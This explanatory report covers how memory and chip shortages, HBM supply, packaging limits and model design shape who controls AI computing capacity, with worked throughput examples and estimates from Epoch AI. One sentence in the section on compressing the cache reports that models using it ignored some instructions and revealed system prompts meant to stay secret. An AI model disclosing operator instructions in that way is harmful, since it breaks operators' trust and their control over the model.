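# How memory and chip shortages shape who controls AI computing capacity

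## AI chips, memory and the companies that make them

AI models run on AI chips, which are processors built to train and run them. These chips are packaged with very fast memory. In late 2026, both this memory and ordinary computer memory are in short supply. Worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory of computers, rose 369% in the year to the third quarter while the volume shipped grew only about 4%, according to figures from the market research firm Counterpoint in TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets as demand for AI data centers drives 369% year-over-year* (2026). Han (2026) reported in October, in *Memory giants lock in up to 70% of capacity under long-term deals*, that up to 70% of memory makers' production capacity is committed to buyers under agreements of three to five years. A few companies own most of the finished chips, with five holding 71% of the world's AI computing capacity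 at the end of 2025, according to an estimate from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

### From silicon to a finished chip

Nvidia's Rubin chip is a useful example of how AI chips are produced. Nvidia designs the processor and buys the manufacturing and parts from other firms, as do AMD, Google and Amazon. These four companies and China's Huawei account for the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

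Production starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips to other firms' designs, builds many copies of the processor's circuits on each wafer, then cuts it into rectangles called dies. Factories measure their capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of wafers they begin to process. A Rubin chip joins two large processor dies made with TSMC's 3-nanometer process, according to the trade blog Hashrate Index. The nanometer figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing, and smaller numbers are newer. The industry calls processor dies "logic" to distinguish them from memory.

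A logic die has some memory of its own, called SRAM. It is the fastest kind of memory, but designers use it sparingly because it costs at least 100 times as much per byte as DRAM, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Memory Wall*. An AI model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which do not fit in SRAM and sit instead in DRAM next to the processor. DRAM loses its contents without power, so data centers also need a third kind of memory, NAND flash, for long-term storage.

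High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of eight or twelve DRAM dies stacked on a base die and linked by vertical connections through the silicon. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) explains that the benefit of this design is very high memory bandwidth, the amount of data that can move between memory and processor each second. More than 1,000 wires connect the processor to a single stack of HBM3E, the generation that most AI chips carried in 2025, so the signals on each wire need not be especially fast. The stack has to sit right against the processor's edge to save time and energy. Only two of the four edges are free for memory, since the other two carry connections to the outside, so more capacity has to be added vertically.

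An ordinary circuit board cannot hold wiring that dense. TSMC instead places the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with fine wiring in it, and mounts the assembly on a base that connects to the rest of the server. This step is called advanced packaging, and TSMC's version is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that today's leading AI chips depend on CoWoS and that HBM has been the scarcest of the three components since 2025. HBM is also the most expensive, and its share of the four big US designers' spending on chip components rose from about half at the start of 2024 to about two-thirds by the end of 2025.

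In its supply-chain model, Epoch AI assumes that a chip uses up its logic wafer about 12 weeks before sale, and its HBM and packaging about 8 weeks before. In between, a designer can own finished processor dies that are not yet usable because they lack memory and packaging. At the end of September 2025, Nvidia had such dies, made by TSMC, for part of its Blackwell generation, Rubin's predecessor.

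### The ordinary DRAM in the same servers

An AI chip needs a general-purpose processor (CPU) nearby to prepare data and run the surrounding software, and the CPU has its own DRAM. In Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack, a cabinet of 72 Rubin chips and 36 CPUs, each Rubin chip carries 288 gigabytes of HBM that can move 19.2 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia's specifications. Each CPU can have up to 1.5 terabytes of LPDDR5X, a low-power DRAM of the kind found in phones. Hashrate Index puts the bandwidth of that memory at 1.2 terabytes a second. So the HBM on one AI chip holds about a fifth as much as the memory of the CPU beside it and moves data sixteen times as fast. (The same blog lists 22 terabytes a second for the HBM, which would widen the gap.)

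A fully equipped rack holds more ordinary memory than HBM, with 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X and roughly 21 terabytes of HBM. For a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 Rubin chips, Nvidia lists up to 30 petabytes of LPDDR5X and 12 petabytes of HBM (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes).

Data centers also run many servers that contain no AI chips. These mostly use DDR5, the standard DRAM for servers and personal computers. DDR5 dies lie flat on a circuit board, while HBM dies are stacked, according to Tom's Hardware. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by using other software, rely heavily on these servers. Counterpoint's analysts attribute much of the demand for conventional DRAM in 2026 to AI agents. TechRadar reports that HBM revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter, but its share of all DRAM revenue fell because DDR and LPDDR revenue grew faster.

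The same few companies make LPDDR and HBM from the same supply of wafers, so phone makers that need LPDDR are bidding against cloud companies that need HBM for factory capacity. In late October 2026, a Counterpoint research director put the price of DRAM at about $2 per gigabit, up from 20 to 30 cents before the shortage, and said the newest HBM was heading toward $4.

### How many suppliers there are

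Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all HBM and most other DRAM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives shares of the HBM market. Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reports the newest figures for DRAM as a whole, which come from TrendForce, another market research firm. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) reports TrendForce's ranking of foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs. All of these figures are estimates by outside analysts.

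| Step | Suppliers and their shares | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | TSMC 72.5% of the pure-play foundry market | Q2 2026 | TrendForce, in Focus Taiwan |
| HBM | SK hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% of revenue | Q2 2026 | Counterpoint Research |
| All DRAM, including HBM | Samsung 37.8%, SK hynix 28.7%, Micron 20.6% of revenue | Q3 2026 | TrendForce, in Evertiq |
| CoWoS packaging | TSMC, essentially all | 2025 | Epoch AI |

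The figure for TSMC understates its position in AI because it covers all chips, including old and simple ones. AI chips need the 3- and 5-nanometer processes, and TSMC has the vast majority of the world's capacity for these.

Three companies still dominate the DRAM market, but their share has fallen since mid-2025 as the Chinese company CXMT has grown from 4% to about 10%. *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, published in July 2026 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, gave the three 95% of global supply. That figure fits mid-2025 better, when Counterpoint put them at 94% of revenue. Evertiq's *DRAM industry revenue surges 59.5% in Q2 as supply lags demand* (2026) reports TrendForce's figure for CXMT, 9.5% in the second quarter. Evertiq's third-quarter article gives no share for CXMT, but the suppliers it lists add up to about 90%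 of revenue, which leaves room for CXMT at roughly the same size as before. The three largest companies together then had 87%. They are the only HBM suppliers Counterpoint lists.

The ranking of the three companies is less settled than their joint hold on the market. SK hynix had 64% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2025 and Samsung 15%, but a year later the gap had shrunk from 49 points to 17, and it may since have closed. Kwon (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reports an estimate by the investment bank Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter of 2026 and SK hynix $7.6 billion. Bernstein based this on South Korean export statistics, matching each company to the provinces where it produces or packages HBM. The method is indirect, and exports from SK hynix's provinces nearly doubled in September alone, so the timing of a few shipments could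 affect the estimate substantially. The bank UBS expects a near tie in 2027, with Samsung at 41% and SK hynix at 39% of the HBM volume shipped.

### From the factory to a workload

A finished AI chip often goes to a company that assembles servers before it reaches the firm that will run it. Chip vendors record the sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, so sales figures include chips that are not yet in use. Installing the hardware and switching it on can take further weeks or months, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The data center also needs networking, storage, cooling and a power supply. With this equipment, an AI data center draws roughly twice as much electricity as its chips alone.

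The largest owners of data centers are the hyperscalers: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. They use some of their chips for their own products and research and rent others to customers. Those customers include AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train leading models.

Developers use the chips mainly for training and inference. In training, the chips repeatedly adjust a model's weights until the model does well on enormous amounts of text and other data. In inference, they run the trained model to answer requests. The model produces its answer in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. For each new token, the chip has to read the weights again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results from the conversation so far. Developers also run many experiments that never become products. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users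 explorer* (2026) infers from reported figures that OpenAI used about half of its capacity for inference in 2025 and the rest for research and training, which together had taken the larger share in 2024.

This computing capacity is called compute. Because chips differ so much, analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chip. They divide the peak number of 8-bit operations (simple, low-precision arithmetic) a chip can perform each second by the H100's figure, then multiply by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

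H100-equivalents do not account for memory. Nvidia's H200 performs as many operations a second as the H100, so it counts as exactly one H100-equivalent, even though it has 141 gigabytes of HBM and the H100 has 80. Epoch AI warns that the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit, and that a chip's real value depends on the job. This matters in a memory shortage because two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can differ a lot in how well they run models for users.

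### Making, contracting, owning and using

"Control" over compute can mean four things, and different companies often hold them.

The companies that make a component, rather than chip designers, decide what to produce and which customers to supply first in a shortage. According to TrendForce, cited in Kwon's article, SK hynix moved part of its capacity to DDR5 and LPDDR5 when it had trouble getting HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, through customers' tests in 2026.

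A contract gives its holder a claim on future output. Long-term agreements fix volumes for several years and set rules for the price. SK hynix had such agreements with 14 major customers in October 2026, according to *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted* (Hsiao, 2026). TrendForce estimates that price ceilings in long-term agreements apply to nearly half of the DRAM volume that customers buy. A letter of intent is weaker because it is a signed statement of a planned deal that usually binds neither side to buy or sell. Patel and colleagues noted in August 2025 that Amazon buys the HBM for its AI chips directly from the memory makers rather than through the firms that help design the chips, so Amazon itself holds the claim on that memory. A company with a claim on memory still needs logic dies and packaging to produce AI chips.

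The owner of AI chips decides who may run work on them and at what price. Ownership is not always obvious, because outside investors may hold part of a data center through a joint venture, and chips can serve as collateral for loans. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without strict legal criteria and counts rented capacity as belonging to the company that rents it out.

AI companies can use chips they don't own. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's median estimate (the 90% range runs from 1.25 to 2.2 million), but owned very little of that hardware. It rented from companies including Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, a company whose business is renting out AI chips. Capacity can also be rented more than once. For example, Microsoft rents some from smaller cloud firms and then rents it to its own customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t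 use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing capacity probably goes to users other than the best-known developers.

Google comes closest to combining the roles. It designs its own AI chips, owns a very large number of them, and has a leading AI developer, Google DeepMind, in-house. But it depends on TSMC and the memory makers for parts, and DeepMind has to share the chips with Google's search and advertising systems and with outside customers, including Anthropic.

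## How memory limits what an AI chip can do

A chip that runs a model moves numbers from memory to the processor and calculates with them, and the slower of these two jobs sets its speed. When the chip is generating text, moving the numbers usually takes longer, so the processor spends most of its time waiting. The amount of memory also determines how many conversations fit on the chip at once. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can therefore limit both how many AI chips companies can build and how much work each chip does.

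### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

Arithmetic intensity is the number of calculations a program performs for each byte it reads from memory. The roofline model, which the computer scientists Williams, Waterman and Patterson introduced in 2009, uses it to predict the highest speed a program can reach on a given chip:

speed = the smaller of (peak calculation speed) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

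On a graph, the limit rises in a straight line and then goes flat. The corner is the chip's balance point, which equals its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth. Below that intensity, faster arithmetic doesn't improve performance.

Nvidia's Rubin has a very high balance point of 2,500 calculations per byte for inference and 1,750 for training. Both ratios come from dividing calculations per second by memory bandwidth, using figures that Nvidia gave at Hot Chips 2026, a chip industry conference, and ServeTheHome published. Nvidia said a 100-megawatt site full of Rubin chips can do 2 sextillion 4-bit calculations a second for inference, and fewer for training, with 800 petabytes a second of memory bandwidth.

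Writing text takes too few calculations per byte read from memory to keep an AI chip's processor busy. For each new token, the chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two calculations per weight. If a weight takes up one byte, a single conversation has an arithmetic intensity of about 2 calculations per byte, and the processor runs at less than a thousandth of its peak. Operators get around this by batching conversations, so the chip reads the weights once and uses them for the next token of each. With 100 conversations, the intensity for the weights rises to 200.

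Reading a prompt is different because the chip has all the tokens from the start. A prompt of 10,000 tokens allows 20,000 calculations for each byte of weights, so calculation speed is the limit. Engineers call this stage prefill and the writing stage decode. The two differ enough that Nvidia announced a separate chip for prefill, the Rubin CPX, in September 2025. *Another Giant Leap* (Patel, Nishball and Chen, 2025) describes the chip as heavily favoring calculation speed over memory bandwidth.

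Because bandwidth often limits inference, Epoch AI uses the total bandwidth of the world's AI chips as a rough proxy for the world's capacity to serve models. In 2026, it estimated that the chips shipped since 2022 had a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second, and that this total was growing 4.1 times a year. Epoch AI multiplied each chip's bandwidth by the number shipped, for the five largest chip designers. Nvidia reports H100 and H200 sales together, so the researchers estimated how many of each were sold. Other assumptions about chip variants gave a range of 68 to 75 million terabytes a second and growth of 4.0 to 4.5 times a year. The total counts all chips shipped, including older ones that may be out of use.

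### The KV cache

Batching works less well in long conversations because of the KV cache. For every token, each layer of the model computes a key and a value, two lists of numbers that later tokens use to find and retrieve relevant information. The chip stores them so that it doesn't have to compute them again. For a model with standard attention (the mechanism that does this lookup), the size in bytes is:

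KV cache = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. KV heads are the sets of keys and values that each layer keeps side by side, and head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the conversation.

All the conversations in a batch share the model's weights, but each has its own cache. Adding conversations therefore increases cache reads and the arithmetic done on them in the same proportion. In a typical design, eight query heads (the parts of the model that do the looking up) share each KV head. If each number in the cache takes 1 byte, the chip does about 16 calculations per byte of cache it reads, regardless of how many conversations are in the batch.

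### What training keeps in memory

Training needs more memory per weight than inference. Besides the weights, the chips hold a gradient for each weight, which shows how to change it to reduce the model's error. They also hold optimizer states, running averages of past gradients that help set the size of each change. In a common recipe, each weight takes 2 bytes, its gradient takes another 2, and its optimizer states and a more precise copy of the weight take 12. At 16 bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights needs 1,120 GB, almost enough to fill four 288 GB chips.

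The chips must also store activations, the intermediate results of each layer, because they use them again when they work backward through the model to compute the gradients. Developers can save memory by discarding most activations and recomputing them later, but this requires up to a third more arithmetic.

Training still tends to reach the arithmetic limit first, because the chips process thousands of tokens each time they read the weights. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception. The model writes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed, so much of the work is ordinary text generation, which depends on memory bandwidth.

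### A worked example

As an illustrative example, a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, might have 70 billion weights stored at 1 byte each, 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. If its cache also uses 1 byte per number, each token adds 163,840 bytes, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs about 16.4 GB of cache.

A chip with 288 GB of memory has 218 GB left after loading the weights, enough for 13 such conversations. It must read the weights and all 13 caches, 283 GB in total, to write one more token in each conversation. At 8 terabytes a second this takes 35 milliseconds, so the chip produces about 367 tokens a second. If the processor can do 5 quadrillion calculations a second, the arithmetic takes only about 1 millisecond of that time.

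With 192 GB and the same bandwidth, the chip holds 7 conversations and produces about 303 tokens a second. Cutting memory by a third cuts the number of conversations by nearly half but output by only 17%, because the chip has less to read at each step. Each user also gets text faster, at 43 tokens a second instead of 28.

If each conversation were only 1,000 tokens long, the larger chip could hold 1,330 of them, and the arithmetic would take slightly longer than reading from memory. So memory is the tighter limit mainly for long documents and for AI agents, which build up a long record of their own actions.

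The example leaves out working space and communication between chips. Many leading models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only some of the weights. The memory savings are limited because all the weights must still be in memory, and a large batch of conversations ends up using most of them.

### Nvidia's move to shorter stacks

Rubin's 288 GB of memory comes from eight HBM4 stacks, each with 12 dies of 3 GB. According to *Nvidia shifts HBM4 mix toward 8-high as memory supply stays tight* (Wang, 2026), Nvidia reportedly asked Samsung and SK hynix in August 2026 to make 8-die stacks a larger share of the HBM4 they supply for its Vera Rubin systems. Wang cites heat, packaging yields and the availability of memory as the reasons. Taller stacks are harder to cool, and one bad die or connection can ruin a whole stack.

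The worked example helps explain why this could be attractive in a shortage. A stack's bandwidth depends on the number of wires and the speed of each, so removing four dies doesn't reduce it. The 192 dies in two 288 GB chips with tall stacks are enough for three 192 GB chips with short ones. The two larger chips hold 26 long conversations and produce about 735 tokens a second, while the three smaller ones hold 21 and produce about 910. Total output rises by about a quarter, but the number of conversations falls by about a fifth because the third chip needs its own copy of the weights.

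The benefit of this trade depends on the model and how operators run it. If the weights took up 140 GB, each small chip would have room for only 3 conversations, and total output would fall by about a quarter. If 72 linked chips share one copy of the 70 GB model, output from the same dies rises by almost half and the number of conversations barely changes. The second case is probably closer to how large customers use Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

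As summarized in 华尔街见闻's *英伟达Rubin Ultra缩水*, SemiAnalysis similarly argues that the cost of bandwidth limits inference more than the cost of capacity does, and that 8-die stacks deliver the same bandwidth with a third fewer dies. But the third chip also needs its own processor dies, packaging and electricity. If any of those were scarcer than HBM, a company would do better with fewer chips and more memory on each. The change also inflates H100-equivalents, a common measure of compute. The same memory dies would now yield 50% more computing capacity by that measure, but they yield only a quarter more text in the single-chip example.

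Nvidia may go further with Rubin Ultra, the chip due after Rubin. The Information, citing three people with direct knowledge, reported that Nvidia was testing at least three versions, some with less memory than it had announced. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* puts the lower-memory versions at 192 or 256 GB, compared with the 1 terabyte Nvidia had shown earlier in the year. On August 4, TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) reported that Nvidia was considering 8-die stacks of HBM4E (the next generation) and 12-die or 8-die stacks of HBM4, but had not made a final decision. TrendForce added that several cloud companies were considering less HBM for their own chips. By September 8, Nvidia was leaning toward 8-die stacks, according to *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026).

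Samsung and SK hynix aim to begin volume shipments of the shorter, 8-die HBM4 stacks to Nvidia in the second quarter of 2027, according to a ZDNet Korea report cited in Wang's *Samsung, SK Hynix eye 2Q27 shipments of 8-layer HBM4 to Nvidia* (2026).

#### Lower bandwidth

Nvidia has also lowered the bandwidth it promises for Rubin, after first demanding memory faster than the industry standard. The HBM4 standard specifies 8 gigabits a second on each wire. TrendForce (2026) reported in January that Nvidia had raised its requirement to more than 11 in the third quarter of 2025, and that all three memory makers had to change their designs. By March, Nvidia was testing HBM4 at both 10 and 11 gigabits a second, and SK hynix was still working to pass at 11, according to Korean press reports relayed by TrendForce (2026).

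Nvidia then cut Rubin's listed bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 terabytes a second. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) dates the change to September, when Nvidia edited its product pages without an announcement. Capacity and peak calculation speed stayed the same. Rubin has eight memory stacks with 2,048 data wires each, so the cut lowers the speed needed per wire from about 10.7 to about 9.4 gigabits a second. Slower memory would therefore be good enough, so Nvidia can probably accept more stacks.

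When bandwidth limits a job, 13% less bandwidth means about 13% fewer tokens a second. Nvidia cut bandwidth further, by 26%, in a smaller system with eight Rubin chips, and reduced that system's memory from 2.3 to 2 terabytes, according to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*.

#### SK hynix's response

Investors worried that shorter stacks would mean lower HBM sales. On its October 28, 2026 earnings call, SK hynix said the shorter stacks showed how far demand exceeds supply. Customers were asking for more than twice what it could deliver, according to 권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*. The company explained that customers have a limited amount of HBM and want to build more AI chips with it, so they take the same total capacity in more stacks, according to 董 (2026), *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. SK hynix said this increases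 the need for base dies and packaging work, and that it had included both in its plans.

SK hynix also said that larger dies would offset much of the lost capacity if customers move from 12 dies of HBM4 to 8 of HBM4E. If an HBM4E die holds 4 GB, a stack shrinks only from 36 to 32 GB. SK hynix sells the product and has an interest in calming investors, but its account of the trade-off matches the arithmetic and TrendForce's independent analysis.

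### Ways to need less memory

Developers and chip designers can also reduce the memory a model needs. The table applies several methods to the worked example, with 100,000-token conversations and 8 terabytes a second of bandwidth. The results are calculations that ignore any extra work a method requires.

| Version of the example | Conversations held | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 288 GB chip, 1 byte per number | 13 | 367 |
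| Weights at half a byte | 15 | 427 |
| Cache at half a byte | 26 | 735 |
| Weights and cache at half a byte | 30 | 855 |
| Cache a quarter of the size | 53 | 1,477 |
| Full cache stored, 2,048 tokens read at each step | 13 | 1,399 |

#### Lower precision

Storing each number in fewer bits, known as quantization, saves memory capacity and bandwidth but introduces rounding error. In *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), Liu and colleagues tested it on open reasoning models of up to 70 billion weights. They found essentially no loss of accuracy with 8-bit weights and activations, or with 4-bit weights alone, but a significant risk of errors below that. A developer that already uses 4-bit weights therefore can't expect to halve them again without losing accuracy.

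#### Compressing the cache

For long conversations, shrinking the cache helps much more than shrinking the weights, as the table shows. In *TurboQuant* (2025), Zandieh and colleagues at Google reported storing the cache at 3.5 bits per number with no loss of quality and at 2.5 bits with a slight loss. At 3.5 bits, the cache is about 4.6 times smaller than at the usual 16 bits and about 2.3 times smaller than at the 8 bits in the worked example. The researchers tested models of only 7 and 8 billion weights, so the result may not carry over fully to the largest models.

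Another approach is to delete the cached tokens that seem least important, but the model may later need some of them. *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025) tested this on prompts with several instructions and found that models began to ignore some instructions entirely while still following others. In some cases, they also revealed system prompts (the operator's instructions) that they were supposed to keep secret. An average benchmark score can hide these failures.

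#### Attention designs with smaller caches

The model in the example already saves memory by having its 64 query heads share KV heads. If each query head had its own KV head, a 100,000-token conversation would need 131 GB instead of 16.4 GB.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek goes further by storing a compressed summary from which the model can reconstruct the keys and values. The company's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that the V3 model's cache takes about 70 kilobytes per token with 2-byte numbers, compared with 328 kilobytes for Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which has the same layer and head counts as the worked example. DeepSeek's cache is less than a quarter of the size, although its model has nine times as many weights.

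Moonshot, another Chinese developer, replaced standard attention in three out of every four layers with a form whose memory use doesn't grow with the conversation. Its paper *Kimi Linear* (2025) reports up to 75% less cache and up to six times faster generation at a million tokens. In Moonshot's own tests, the model also did better than a comparable one with full attention. It had 48 billion weights and used 3 billion per token.

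Some model designs reduce how much data the chip reads from memory but not how much it stores there. DeepSeek's experimental V3.2 model, from September 2025, picks out 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one and reads only their entries in the main cache. In the worked example, this would nearly quadruple the speed, but the chip could still hold only 13 conversations. (The calculation leaves out the smaller index that the model searches to find those tokens.) Such a model benefits less from high bandwidth and more from capacity, which weakens the case for 8-die stacks.

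The main drawback of these designs is that a developer has to choose them before training a model or retrain an existing one. Companies that train their own models can do this more easily than companies that run other people's models, and two companies that rent identical chips can get very different amounts of work out of them.

#### Moving data to ordinary DRAM or flash

A chip doesn't need a conversation's cache while the user is reading or an agent is waiting for another program. It can move the cache to the ordinary DRAM of the CPU next to it and fetch it back later. At the 1.2 terabytes a second that Hashrate Index lists for that memory, fetching a 16.4 GB cache takes about 14 milliseconds. Rebuilding it from the text would take the chip in the example more than 5 seconds, even at its peak speed.

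Keeping the cache in CPU memory or flash doesn't work for active conversations, because the chip rereads the cache for every token. With the cache in CPU memory, a single conversation could generate at most about 73 tokens a second, and any others would share that bandwidth. Flash is slower, and even a fast drive that reads 14 GB a second would take more than a second to load one cache.

Ordinary DRAM is scarce too. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Cuts Vera CPU Memory Configuration* (June 2026) reports that Nvidia decided to halve the CPU memory in its Vera Rubin modules because its suppliers' early plans for 2027 allotted it too little DRAM. As with HBM, the company chose to ship more modules with less memory in each. This leaves less room next to each chip to store idle conversations.

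That makes flash more attractive. SK hynix said in October that it was expanding its supply of drives designed to hold KV caches. It is also working with the flash maker SanDisk on high-bandwidth flash. SanDisk planned to give customers the first samples by the end of 2026, according to a related story listed with 第一财经's *TrendForce：2027年DRAM供给持续紧张，英伟达评估下调Rubin Ultra HBM配置* (2026). But flash prices are rising too, and SK hynix's average price rose by around 25% in the third quarter of 2026.

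#### Chips built around on-chip memory

A chip can avoid HBM by keeping the model in SRAM, the fast memory on the processor die. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU, based on technology from the chip company Groq, has 500 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 terabytes a second, according to Wccftech. It can do 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit calculations a second, so its balance point is 8 calculations per byte. That suits text generation far better than Rubin's, which is about 2,500.

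The drawback is that each chip holds little data. The 70 GB of weights in the worked example would fill 140 of these chips, and each long conversation would need another 33. Holding the weights and all 13 conversations would take 566 chips, compared with one chip that has HBM. This can make sense for customers who will pay for very fast answers, or for the parts of a model that need the most bandwidth. It also avoids the DRAM shortage but requires more of TSMC's advanced logic wafers.

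### Whether savings reduce the demand for memory

A common reply is that these savings increase the total need for memory, because cheaper AI attracts more use. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal.

The claim depends on how much use grows when the price of a token falls. If a method halves the memory needed per token, total demand for memory rises only if people then want more than twice as many tokens. Demand for tokens could easily grow by less than that, especially where memory is only part of the cost of a token, so the price falls by less than half.

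The events of 2026 support the weaker claim that buyers who save memory during a shortage still buy all they can get. TrendForce said Nvidia's smaller CPU memory did not reflect lower overall demand, because Nvidia planned to ship more modules. TrendForce expects HBM shipments to grow 50–60% in 2027 and still fall short of demand. SK hynix said shorter stacks had not changed its forecast for HBM demand.

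None of this shows that savings raise demand. As long as memory makers sell everything they produce, total purchases don't show how much buyers would have wanted without the savings. Demand also grew for other reasons in the same period, including the spread of AI agents. SK hynix's report of requests for more than twice its supply may overstate demand, because buyers who expect rationing have a reason to ask for more than they need.

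If requests really are just over twice the supply, SK hynix would still sell out if every customer halved its memory needs and use didn't grow. If all memory needs fell to a quarter, it would have unsold capacity unless use grew. The cache methods can achieve a reduction that large for long conversations, but they don't shrink the weights, and they spread only as developers replace their models.

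Until supply catches up, a saving first benefits companies that already have chips, because they can serve more users with the hardware they own or rent. A company without chips benefits only if the saving lowers rental prices or frees capacity that someone is willing to sell.

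## Which component limits the number of AI chips

The number of AI chips that companies can build depends on the component in shortest supply. Each chip needs processor dies, HBM and a slot on an advanced packaging line, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of another:

chips = the smallest of (processor dies ÷ dies per chip), (packaging slots) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

Suppose a chip uses two processor dies and eight HBM stacks, like Nvidia's Rubin. In one month, its designer gets 240 good dies, 110 packaging slots and 800 stacks. There are enough dies for 120 chips and enough slots for 110, but only enough stacks for 100, so the designer builds 100. More dies would not increase output. If the supply of stacks grows by 20%, there is enough memory for 120 chips, but output rises by only 10% because packaging is now the limit. With ten more slots as well, the designer can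 build 120 chips, using all the dies, slots and stacks.

Some packages also fail, which wastes the dies and memory already attached to them. If 95% succeed, 100 sets of parts make 95 chips. A higher packaging yield therefore raises output no matter which component is scarce.

The rule assumes that a chip's design is fixed, but designers can change it, as Nvidia is doing with shorter memory stacks. Different chips also need the components in different proportions, so one company may run short of memory while another runs short of processor dies.

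### Epoch AI's estimates for 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's component study covers the four big US chip designers: Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the researchers estimated how many components each company used in every quarter of 2024 and 2025. They started with the number of chips sold and shifted it back to when the factories used the parts. They then added unsold inventory, including chips blocked from sale by export controls, and multiplied the total by the number of parts each chip needs, allowing for failures.

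To turn these amounts into shares, the researchers also needed the world's total supply, which they had to infer:

- For processor wafers, they divided TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometer processes by an assumed price, about $20,000 for a 3-nanometer wafer. They took TSMC's share of world capacity to be about 90%.
- For CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging, they drew a straight line between analysts' estimates of capacity at the end of each year.
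- For HBM, they measured supply in dollars and started from Micron's figures for the whole market, $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

The four designers' combined shares show the limit moving from packaging to memory:

| Quarter | Share of CoWoS capacity | Share of HBM by value |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| Q1 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Q4 2025 | 84% | 97% |

Packaging was the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity from about 39,000 to about 66,000 wafers a month over the year. Meanwhile, US chip designers moved to chips with more memory and bought the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese companies could no longer get under US export controls.

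Epoch AI estimates that across 2025 the four designers used over 90% of both HBM and CoWoS but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. The *Methodology* gives 87% for CoWoS and 10% for processor wafers. The two calculations use different assumed delays between making the parts and selling the chip, so they cover different periods of supply.

The shares are only indirect evidence of a limit, because what the four designers didn't use includes other companies' purchases and errors in the estimates as well as idle capacity. Phone and computer chips kept TSMC's advanced lines busy, so the low share for processor wafers doesn't mean it had many to spare. Epoch AI calls these wafers a softer limit because AI chip designers could outbid other customers for them. To get more HBM or packaging, they mostly had to wait for new capacity. Epoch AI also reports more direct signs of an HBM shortage: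 all three memory makers had effectively sold out, and customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK hynix.

#### How certain the estimates are

The researchers ran the calculation 10,000 times with different plausible values for the uncertain inputs. In about 5% of the runs, the four designers' estimated use of HBM in 2025 exceeded the world's supply, which is impossible. This almost never happened for CoWoS. Epoch AI recommends in its *FAQ* relying on annual totals when a single quarter looks surprising.

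The 97% share for HBM in late 2025 is especially sensitive to assumptions about inventory. Under Epoch AI's middle assumptions, about $1 billion of that quarter's $11.2 billion of HBM went into Nvidia's stock of parts. That memory was unavailable to other buyers but didn't go into finished chips that quarter. Leaving it out would lower the share to about 88%, which is still higher than at the start of the year.

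Nvidia's share of HBM rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, close to TrendForce's 2025 estimate of 68%. The HBM market roughly doubled in value, but the value of the HBM Nvidia used nearly tripled, from $8.4 billion to $24.3 billion, mainly because memory per chip rose from 80 gigabytes on the H100 to 288 on the B300.

#### What the components cost

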